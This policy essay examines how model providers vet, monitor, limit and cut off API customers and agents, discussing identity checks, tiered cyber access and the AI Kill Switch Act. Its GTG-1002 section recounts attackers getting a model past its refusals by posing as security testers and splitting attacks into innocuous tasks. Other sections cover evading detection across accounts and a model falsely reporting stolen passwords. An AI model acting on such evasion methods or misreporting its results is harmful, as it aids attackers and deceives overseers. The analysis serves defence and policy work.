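| Access by tier | Use of the most dangerous capabilities by people nobody has vetted | An application, or a less useful model | The provider, using its own criteria |
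| Contract terms | Resale, and uses that a customer would not risk a lawsuit over | Legal advice and liability | The provider, though large customers can negotiate |
| Withdrawal | Further use by a customer the provider no longer trusts | Loss of a working product, perhaps through no fault of its own | The provider, within the limits of the contract |

These checks apply to whoever holds the API account. When the software firm signs up, the provider learns about the firm but not about the furniture shop or its bookkeeper. A criminal who would fail the provider's checks might therefore subscribe to the product of a company that passed them. A law could require builders to check their own customers too, but each extra layer of checks would add expense and leave copies of people's documents with another company.

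### Checking identity

In April 2025 OpenAI introduced Verified Organization, a check that unlocked advanced models for organisations whose representative showed a government-issued ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). By October 2026 it had separate checks for businesses and individuals, described in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. OpenAI asks a business for its legal name, address and official documents, and may ask about the intended use. It asks an individual for a physical ID and sometimes a selfie. It does not check every customer, and those who fail keep any access they already had.

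Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and this rule probably achieves more than the ID check itself. It stops someone whom OpenAI has banned from verifying a new account with the same passport, so they need another person's ID each time. Criminals can buy or steal IDs, but that takes money and time. The check can't detect intentions, so a first-time criminal with a genuine passport would pass.

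An established firm with valid documents should find OpenAI's identity check easy. The check mainly burdens people it rejects by mistake, because OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result and that it gives no further details about a particular decision. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a solo developer describes submitting a Taiwanese ID in Chinese for an account in English. The system found a mismatch and then would not let the developer try again with a passport. One unverified complaint cannot show how common such errors are, but a law that made identity checks compulsory should at least guarantee a second attempt.

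### Reviewing products before launch

OpenAI used to examine its customers much more closely. It opened its GPT-3 API in June 2020 as a private beta with a waiting list, and developers needed its approval before releasing an application to the public. In November 2021 it removed the waiting list, citing progress on safety. A year later it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring instead.

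Reviewing every product would probably be hard to sustain. If customers submitted 100,000 applications a year, each took an hour to assess, and a reviewer worked 1,700 hours a year, the provider would need about 59 reviewers. It would need about 700 if every builder changed its tools monthly and each change required a new review. Even then, the software firm could pass a review with a tool that only searches invoices and add the payment tool the next day.

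In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane named this kind of control "structured access". The developer keeps the model and lets people use it without being able to download it. For this to work, the developer must restrict what people do with the model and prevent them from getting around those restrictions by modifying or copying it. An API is better at preventing modification than at controlling use, because customers can't alter the model directly but can hide what they want its outputs for.

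A customer can also lie in a statement of use. *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, gives a hypothetical in which two people submit the same request to map a network's exposed services. One is testing a rural hospital's defences and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. The provider can't distinguish them by the request, so it has to ask about the people. The paper argues that the honest one will disclose everything and the criminal will pretend to, so the check will "filter for candor, more so than criminality".

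That is a strong objection to relying on an unsupported statement. The objection is weaker if the provider asks for evidence, such as a business registration and written permission from the hospital, because the gang would then have to forge documents. Even a false statement may be useful, since the provider can compare it with the customer's later requests. For most products, though, a short statement is probably enough. Asking the software firm for evidence that it sells bookkeeping software would delay the firm and protect hardly anyone.

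### Tiers for dangerous capabilities

Closer checks make more sense for capabilities that could do serious damage, and in 2026 providers applied them to cybersecurity. The skills needed to find a weakness in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or a thief exploit it. In February OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which verified individuals' identities automatically and gave a limited set of organisations less restricted models. In April OpenAI added more tiers and made GPT-5.4-Cyber available to customers in the highest ones.

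Anthropic was more restrictive with its Mythos Preview model, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. In April, only about 40 organisations were getting access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A group that small is easier to vet and supervise, but most people who defend computer systems could not use the model. OpenAI's approach could help many more of them, but it depends more on how well the company distinguishes defenders from attackers.

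By the end of November, OpenAI's programme was part of a product suite called Daybreak and had two tiers above standard access. Daybreak Blue is for work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents, and Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. "Reduced refusals" in the table means the model answers more security requests than it would for other customers, though some safeguards still apply.

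| Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and supported earlier models | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
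| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

The tiers control only some uses of a single model. Any customer with access to GPT-6.2 Astra may use it for bookkeeping, whatever their Daybreak status. A regulator could copy this feature to confine the checks to people who want help with risky work.

According to OpenAI, the standard safeguards stay in place for an approved customer until an administrator enables Daybreak for particular people or projects and the customer switches it on for the request. GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. These limits are useful because an approved company can still have a password or key stolen. A thief with a key to one of its ordinary projects would still face the standard safeguards.

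OpenAI decides who qualifies based on identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It states that buying a contract does not guarantee approval. The ecosystem criterion probably favours large organisations, because a company that maintains widely used software can protect more people than a lone researcher can. The criterion is a reasonable way to ration a dangerous tool, but applicants can't easily tell whether they meet it. Individuals can apply only for Blue. A few have Red as an exception, but OpenAI offers no way to apply for an exception.

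Approved customers may not resell Daybreak access or build it into products for others. This addresses the risk of criminals gaining access through an approved builder, but it also excludes honest agent builders. A start-up selling an agent that finds security flaws could use Daybreak on its own systems but not in its product. OpenAI directs such companies to a separate partner programme.

### The Cursor dispute

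A provider that can refuse new customers must still decide what to do about an existing customer it no longer trusts. The best-documented recent case involves Cursor, a coding tool that offers developers models from several companies. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in mid-August 2026 for $60 billion, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's contract on 12 November and would not supply it with future models, including Astra.

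OpenAI explained that it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, but it did not accuse Cursor or its users of misuse. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both companies. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days.

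OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended the access without a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced an agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and gain the GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, but Clubic found almost no detail about these protections. OpenAI did not explain why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, but notes that nothing confirms them.

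Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the new terms solved the problem OpenAI described in August, or how much that problem had to do with safety. OpenAI's own Codex competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. OpenAI's stated reason and its commercial interest both favored the withdrawal, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

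The cutoff would have left a large gap as a way of controlling agents. IDC noted that developers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own API keys, so the same scaffold would have called the same models through a different account. To block a scaffold it considers dangerous, a provider would have to recognise the scaffold's requests, whichever account they come from.

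Anthropic has also restricted other companies' scaffolds. In June 2025 it cut most of the direct access to Claude models for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. In January 2026 it blocked outside scaffolds from running on flat-price Claude subscriptions, so their users had to use the API, which charges by usage. These decisions seem to have had more to do with OpenAI's expected purchase of Windsurf and the cost of heavy use than with any danger from the agents.

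Customers have little legal protection against such a decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that European rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those a provider cuts off. Cursor had a negotiated contract and a rich new owner, while the six-person software firm would probably have neither.

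### Proposals to make the checks compulsory

Know-your-customer rules already require banks to verify who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed similar duties for companies that rent out computing power, storage and networks ("infrastructure as a service") and for their foreign resellers, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. Providers would have to identify their foreign customers and report transactions that could help someone outside the United States train a large model for malicious cyber activity. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* adds that the rule would require audits and government approval of each company's identification programme, and that violations could bring civil and criminal penalties.

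The proposal rests on a 2021 executive order and parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the text.

Even if Commerce adopted the rule, it might not apply to an ordinary model API. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes a definition that covers a service only if the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". The software firm runs its scaffold on its own server and sends text to a model that the provider chose, so it probably runs no software of its own on the provider's machines. A hosted agent fits the definition better because it can run a customer's code on a machine the provider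 supplies. The rule might therefore require an identity check for a foreign customer's hosted agent but not for the same agent on the customer's own server. To cover both, Congress would need to name access to models explicitly.

The 2026 bills do not clearly do this. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several of them:

- The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September, would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology for guidelines on tracking agents and verifying who built them.
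- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways of shutting their systems down, which could include stopping users' access.
- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Verifying builders is the closest of these measures to a know-your-customer check, but guidelines do not oblige a provider to refuse anyone. The kill-switch bill requires a way to withdraw access, which is most useful in an emergency.

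Another bill, the BLADE Act, could indirectly lead to identity checks. It would have the government publish a list of foreign entities that engage in "distillation", or training a model on another model's outputs, and impose export controls and sanctions on them (Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week*, 2026). Providers would need to know who their customers are to reliably refuse listed entities.

Progress has been slow. By mid-September, none of the 11 House bills that cleared committee in July had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was pending in a different committee. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill could be eligible for a vote in December.

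The EU has gone further, mostly through its voluntary code of practice. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, whereas the code requires extensive measures to prevent it. The code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. One safeguard it gives as an example is limiting API access to vetted users at first, then gradually widening it. Providers may choose other safeguards if these reduce the risk enough, and they still decide who gets access, but they must justify their safeguards to the AI Office.

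### Privacy and wrongful refusals

Cato's privacy objection extends well beyond passport checks. Cato imagines a law that requires a provider to ask a company how many accounts it wants, what share of them will do cyber work and what that work involves, and then to keep the company's logs for at least 30 days. The answers might reveal which of the company's clients had unrepaired security flaws. Combined across thousands of customers, they would give a thief a list of targets. Cato also expects that researchers and journalists who know the government may read their questions will stop asking how attacks work, or move to foreign and open-weight models.

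Most of this danger comes from the logs and task descriptions. A narrower law could require the provider to check a customer's ID, record that the customer passed, and delete the copy. That would protect privacy better but leave investigators with less evidence after a crime, so it suits ordinary access more than the highest cyber tier.

Cato also compares the idea with American banking law, which requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. It reports that in one year the regime cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 tax authority investigations, about one per 100,000 reports. These figures are weaker evidence against the idea than they seem, because other agencies can also use the reports. The comparison also fits a duty to report better than a duty to check, since a bank takes the cash and files a form, while a model provider can turn a suspicious customer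 away. Cato is more persuasive on evasion. People split their cash deposits to stay below $10,000, and splitting a task among several accounts or providers would take less effort and be harder to detect.

The strongest reason to keep the checks narrow is that they might exclude many honest people. If a check rejects 90% of criminals and 1% of honest applicants, the share of rejected applicants who are honest depends heavily on how many of each group apply.

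| | Everyone who wants API access | Applicants for a cyber tier |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Criminals among them | 100 | 100 |
| Criminals rejected | 90 | 90 |
| Honest applicants rejected | 9,999 | 99 |

In this invented example, the universal check turns away about 111 honest people for every criminal, while the check on the cyber tier turns away about one. Any check that makes some mistakes will follow the same pattern. The universal check might still be worthwhile if it stopped criminals who could do great harm with ordinary access, but tiers exist to keep the most harmful capabilities away from those criminals. Cato accepts know-your-customer checks for early access to the most capable systems, so it disagrees with supporters mainly about how far the checks should extend.

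### Small builders and the provider's own interests

Small builders will probably find repeated checks harder than a single one. The software firm could probably gather its registration documents in an afternoon, but with six employees it would struggle to prepare a new application every time it added a tool. Cato warns that compliance costs could protect the largest AI companies from competition. A law could reduce this risk by requiring one identity check that every provider accepts and reserving product reviews for builders who want the most dangerous capabilities.

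A harder problem is that the company controlling access may also compete with the customer, as OpenAI does with Cursor, and could present a commercial refusal as a safety measure. Competition among providers limits this power somewhat, especially for builders whose agents already support models from several providers, but it would not help if all the strongest providers refused the same customer.

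Providers can reply that they often see abuse before anyone else and cannot wait for a judge while an agent attacks a hospital. That justifies immediate suspension in an emergency, but not leaving the final decision to the provider. A law could let a provider suspend an account immediately on evidence of serious harm, then require it to give its reasons to an independent reviewer within, say, ten days. The reviewer could withhold from the customer any reasons that would show a criminal how to avoid detection. Outside emergencies, the provider would have to publish its criteria for refusing access and apply them equally to competitors and other customers.

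Under such a law, the software firm would still lose access on the night its agent wiped the supplier's database. But if the firm then replaced the tool that ran code with one that could only download invoices, it could ask the reviewer to restore its account, which would also restore bookkeeping for the shops that depended on it.

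## Recognising and limiting agents through the API

A provider can suspend an account only after someone notices a reason to. Entry checks happen before the customer has done anything, so after that the provider must rely on traffic, meaning the requests the customer sends and the responses it receives. Traffic often shows that a customer is running an agent, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the agent is harming anyone.

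### What traffic reveals

The bookkeeping agent would be easy to recognise. Its requests describe a payment tool and later include that tool's results, often within seconds. Each request repeats the exchange so far, so the provider can link the requests in one run by matching their opening text. The provider could store a hash of that text, which is a short code computed from it, instead of the text itself.

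| Signal | What it suggests | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Declared tools | Actions the scaffold may be able to carry out | The builder writes the descriptions, and some scaffolds declare no tools |
| Returned tool results | What the agent has found or done | The results may be test data |
| A long chain of linked requests | A task running without a person | A person may be approving each step; a scaffold that summarises earlier steps breaks the chain |
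| Many parallel sessions | Several agents working on one job | A product with many customers looks the same |
| Requests at all hours | No person at the keyboard | Customers may live in different time zones |
| Far more input than output | The model is sorting through data | So is a model that summarises contracts |

Most honest builders have no reason to hide these signals, so a provider could probably identify most agents on its API, but identifying the dangerous ones is harder. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 and checked which features were associated with high scores.

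Several obvious features predicted an account's score poorly. The correlation with the score was only 0.27 for the number of attack techniques an account used, and the user's technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score (1 would be a perfect match). Whether people used the chatbot, the API or a coding agent made no clear difference. The best marker of a high score was lateral movement, or moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used the model for this averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

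These results suggest that a provider has to examine what customers ask for, because it learns little from counting requests or tools. But Guru and colleagues studied only banned accounts, so we can't tell from their figures how many honest security testers would look the same. Anthropic also designed the score, which partly measures how much the model contributed to the harm, so accounts that used the model inside a victim's network were likely to score highly.

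### What the provider cannot see

As the invoice example showed, a provider sees a description of an action, not its effect. The model's outputs can also be wrong. In an espionage campaign investigated by Anthropic in 2025, Anthropic's Claude model sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A provider that treated such claims as true would record break-ins that never happened.

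Traffic also doesn't show who gave the order. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI API keys from an organisation they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The account belonged to a victim, so checking its owner's identity would not have identified the attackers.

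The software firm in the bookkeeping example creates a more ordinary version of this problem. If 300 shops use its product, all their instructions reach the provider through one account. The firm could label each shop's requests with its own random code, which wouldn't reveal the shop's name. The provider could then suspend one shop without interrupting the other 299. This would depend on the firm's honesty, but most firms would have a good reason to cooperate.

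Activity is hardest to detect when it is divided among several accounts or providers. One account might list a company's servers, a second might check a password and a third might summarise a database. Each request could come from an ordinary IT department. A provider can try to link its own accounts through shared payment details or similar text, but it cannot see requests sent to its competitors.

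### Ten thousand false alarms

As with identity checks, the rarity of malicious customers means that even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector flags 95% of the malicious accounts and 1% of the honest ones. The share of flagged accounts that are malicious is:

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.9%

If a reviewer needs half an hour for each alert, the 10,094 alerts will take about 5,000 hours, or three people's work for a year. Banning every flagged account without review would remove about 105 honest customers for each malicious one.

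A second check can improve this greatly. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of the malicious accounts that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones.

| Stage | Malicious accounts | Honest accounts | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the first check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After a second check using different evidence | 86 | 200 | 30% |
| After a second check that repeats the first one's mistakes | 86 | 3,000 | 2.8% |

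The 286 remaining alerts would take one reviewer about a month. However, the checks now miss 14 malicious accounts instead of five. The improvement depends on the second check using different evidence from the first. If the first looks for network-scanning tools and the second looks for requests that resemble a break-in, both will probably flag a security tester working for a hospital. The last row shows the result if such overlap makes the second check wrongly confirm 30% of honest accounts.

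Proof that the hospital authorised the test would be better evidence, because it comes from outside the traffic. Anthropic has moved in this direction by sending riskier requests that could help either attackers or defenders through a verification programme for security professionals, according to Guru and colleagues.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of a provider detecting a harmful agent. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had built a scaffold around Claude Code and used it to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

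People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as using a stolen password. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. The group got the model to cooperate by claiming to be security companies testing their clients' defences, and it divided the attacks into tasks that each seemed harmless on their own.

*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), the record of a December 2025 hearing, explains how Anthropic detected the attacks. The company used classifiers, which are models trained to recognise misuse, and YARA rules, which search for patterns associated with malicious software. One of these systems triggered a staff investigation, which found a network of many accounts, each running separate instances of the model on parts of the attacks.

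At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is too fast for a person typing. The model received far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files. Anthropic also noticed that the operators kept Chinese working hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays, and used this as part of its evidence about who they were. An agent's traffic can therefore still reveal the habits of the people supervising it.

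Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, told the committee that the company detected the operation within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. When Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long, Graham said the attackers had hidden their network connections, divided up their tasks and falsely claimed to be testing security.

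Two weeks is a long time given the speed of the attacks. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model needed one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person needed two to ten minutes to review its work. In another, the model took two to six hours to extract and sort a database. Anthropic also had favourable conditions, because it can follow a task more easily in Claude Code than on its public API.

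Anthropic banned the accounts, warned affected organisations, worked with the authorities and shared technical details with other AI companies. It also improved its classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. By June 2026 its most capable models had safeguards that immediately blocked some prohibited requests, such as requests to develop ransomware.

Outside researchers doubted parts of Anthropic's account. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, a security specialist, who asked why models would cooperate so much more with attackers than with everyone else. The article also questions the value of automation that succeeded against so few targets. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, objected that the attackers had invented nothing new. He told CyberScoop that the report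 contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations use to look for the same attack. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same criticism.

The doubts about novelty matter little for API controls, because attackers can still steal a database with an old technique. The lack of evidence matters more, because Anthropic holds the logs and outsiders cannot check its estimate of autonomy or its claim to have detected the group within two weeks. A single detected campaign also does not show how many others a provider missed.

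Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 addresses some of this criticism by including indicators of compromise for a Russian espionage group. Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods in July. Anthropic also reports that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker it investigates, including individuals, and that anyone can now download similar scaffolds.

### Limits on what an agent can do

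Detection takes time, so a provider may also want limits that apply before anyone has identified a problem. The simplest is a cap on each account's request rate. Suppose an attack needs 20,000 requests and the cap is 1,000 an hour. One account would need 20 hours, but ten accounts could finish in two. Rate caps are therefore much more useful if the provider also makes it hard for one person to open many accounts.

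A spending cap has a similar weakness, because the price of using a model has little to do with the harm an agent can do. The bookkeeping agent needs only three requests, costing perhaps a few pence, to pay a forged invoice. But a cap can limit the damage from a faulty loop or a stolen key. The provider could set it at five times an account's usual daily spending and let the software firm raise it before a busy month-end.

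Requiring a person's approval for risky tools would target harm more directly. When the model outputs a payment request, the provider could hold it until somebody at the furniture shop confirms it on the provider's website. The builder couldn't skip this step, as it could if the step were in its own scaffold. However, the provider would have to recognise the tool from its description, and a dishonest builder could describe a payment as a "record update". People also tend to approve requests without reading them carefully, as Anthropic's experiment with testers showed.

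The provider gains much more control by running the tools on its own servers. If the agent that wiped the timber supplier's database had run its code on a machine that could open only the supplier's invoice pages, it could not have used the password it found. But this works only for customers who use the provider's tools, and GTG-1002 ran standard hacking software on its own machines. To prevent that, Anthropic would have had to stop its models from calling tools that customers run themselves, which would also disable most ordinary agents.

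Logging lets the provider work out what happened and whom to warn, although it doesn't stop anything by itself. A log can also help an honest customer prove that a suspension was a mistake. For this, it should record which check flagged the account and who reviewed the alert.

Suspension is the most powerful limit, so providers should use it only when the evidence is strong. In the base-rate example, an account flagged once has less than a 1% chance of being malicious, which might justify a lower rate cap but not a ban. If the second check also flags the account, the chance rises to 30%, and the provider could reasonably pause the riskiest tools and have somebody review the account the same day. Evidence of an attack in progress would justify suspending the account immediately.

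### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want large companies to have these controls ready. They introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In August, Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology policy, listed the bill as under deliberation. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) names autonomous "agentic" systems as one reason for the bill.

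The bill avoids having to define an agent. The draft on Lieu's website, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company must comply if it offers such a system to others through an API or similar service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The six-person software firm would be exempt, but its model provider might well be covered.

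Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, and suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern". Suspending a use pattern could let a provider block a dangerous scaffold across many accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident.

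After such an incident, the secretary could order a company to take proportionate action, including a complete shutdown. Incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

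The bill would probably have done little to shorten the GTG-1002 campaign. It requires companies to have a switch, but apart from emergency orders it doesn't specify when they must use it, and Anthropic could already ban accounts. It is also unclear whether the campaign would count as an incident, because the draft doesn't define "operator". The operator could be Anthropic, which didn't intend the break-ins, or the hackers, who did. The loss-of-control category, by contrast, is too broad because it sets no minimum amount of harm. A minor mistake by one agent could arguably allow an order against a model that thousands of businesses use, although the order would still have to be proportionate.

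Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) presents the bill as a possible knee-jerk reaction to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Lieu's draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which weakens that criticism. The magazine also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who doubts that the government could act quickly enough to stop an intrusion and fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety.

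Thierer is probably right that the emergency orders would be slow, since the secretary can act only after deciding that an incident has occurred, and must consult other officials. But the objection doesn't apply to the duty to maintain controls, because companies could use those controls within minutes. A legislature worried about political misuse could keep that duty and require a judge's approval for any shutdown lasting longer than a few days.

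### How stockbrokers limit automated orders

Financial regulators already make one company limit what another company's software can do. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers that give customers access to stock exchanges. The broker's systems must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit limit or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must generally run these controls itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

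The EU's MiFID II directive has similar rules for "direct electronic access", in which a client sends orders to a market using an investment firm's trading code. The firm must check that the client is suitable, set trading and credit limits, and monitor the orders. MiFID II also requires trading venues to be able to identify algorithm-generated orders through flags from their members. An equivalent rule for APIs could require builders to mark requests from agents, which would give providers better information about honest customers at little cost.

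The Knight Capital case shows why the limits must work automatically. On 1 August 2012, Knight, a large American broker, began using new trading software, but a technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. An old function on that server kept sending orders after customers had received their shares. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

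Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected this limit to anything that could stop the orders. The company paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under Rule 15c3-5. A model provider would similarly fail to act on warnings if it left 10,000 alerts unread.

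The comparison with brokers fails because a request to a model has no figure that software can check against a limit. A stock order includes a price and a size, so a broker's software can multiply 10,000 shares by $25 and compare the $250,000 total with the customer's limit. A request to find weaknesses in a hospital's network may prevent a disaster or cause one, with the same wording and price in either case. A provider could check the amount in a payment tool's arguments, but only if the builder declared the tool honestly.

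A broker also has more financial reason than a model provider to set limits, because it may have to cover a customer's losing trades. A model provider usually earns more when customers send more requests, and someone else bears most of the harm.

Some of the rules for brokers would still work well for API providers. A law could require providers to set caps in advance, keep them out of customers' control, test them regularly and make a named executive responsible for them. Those caps would stop a runaway loop, much as a working limit could have stopped Knight's orders, but not a fraud that needs only three requests.

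### Privacy and confidentiality

All this monitoring requires software, and sometimes people, to read customers' traffic. The bookkeeping agent's requests contain the timber supplier's account number, although the supplier never agreed to the provider's terms. A law firm's agent may send confidential advice, and a hospital's agent medical records. The provider may also compete with the customer whose product it is examining, as OpenAI does with Cursor.

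In the base-rate example, staff who read the traffic of every account flagged by the first check would intrude on the privacy of 9,999 honest customers to find 95 malicious ones. A good second check would reduce the number of honest customers affected to 200. A law could therefore require an automated second check before anyone reads a customer's text, except in an emergency. It could also ban providers from using what they read for anything except security, and require them to record every employee who opens a file.

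Deleting all traffic immediately would protect privacy better, but it would make divided work almost impossible to detect. The provider needs some history to connect a server list on Monday with a password check on Thursday. It could compromise by deleting the text of unflagged requests after a few days and keeping times, tool names and hashes for longer. Even those records can help identify people, as when the timing of lunch breaks and holidays helped Anthropic identify GTG-1002's operators.

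Confidentiality also makes it harder to hold providers to account. Publishing the logs would have let critics test Anthropic's claims, but it might have exposed the victims' data. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt non-public information that companies give the secretary from freedom of information laws, so independent researchers would learn little from these disclosures. An outside auditor bound by secrecy could instead examine a sample of cases and publish the provider's rates of error and delay.

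Some customers will find even limited monitoring unacceptable. A hospital can avoid it by running an open-weight model on its own computers, where no provider sees the requests. Criminals can also avoid monitoring this way.

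## What API controls do not reach

An API control works only if people reach the model through a company. Someone who runs a downloaded model does not, and when a thief uses a customer's key, the company has checked the customer and not the thief. When a developer's own staff run the agents, there is no customer to check. Even an honest customer may get a model to do more than it did in the provider's tests before release.

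### How soon an equal model can be downloaded

If a provider reserves its best hacking model for vetted customers, the restriction keeps that ability from criminals only until somebody publishes an equally good open-weight model.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones in general ability since January. For hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave a range of four to seven months. AISI had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese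 company Z.ai, as the best open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed or widened since July.

All these estimates measure how long ago a closed model reached the level of a given open model. They don't predict when an open model will match today's best closed one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model. In June it scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the leading closed model already scored 60.

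The difference matters most after a sudden advance. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and its estimate can't show whether open models will soon match them. In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent frontier models, and CAISI had reached a similar verdict on GLM-5.2. Restricting a model like Mythos Preview might therefore stay effective for longer than seven months, though restricting one that open models already match achieves very little.

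### What the delay buys

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Suppose a closed model can find 10,000 flaws in companies' software, and its provider shares it only with vetted defenders, who repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. The table shows how many flaws are left when criminals can download an equally capable model.

| Lag of open models | Flaws left if defenders start at once | Flaws left if vetting defenders takes two months |
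|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Four months | 4,096 | 6,400 |
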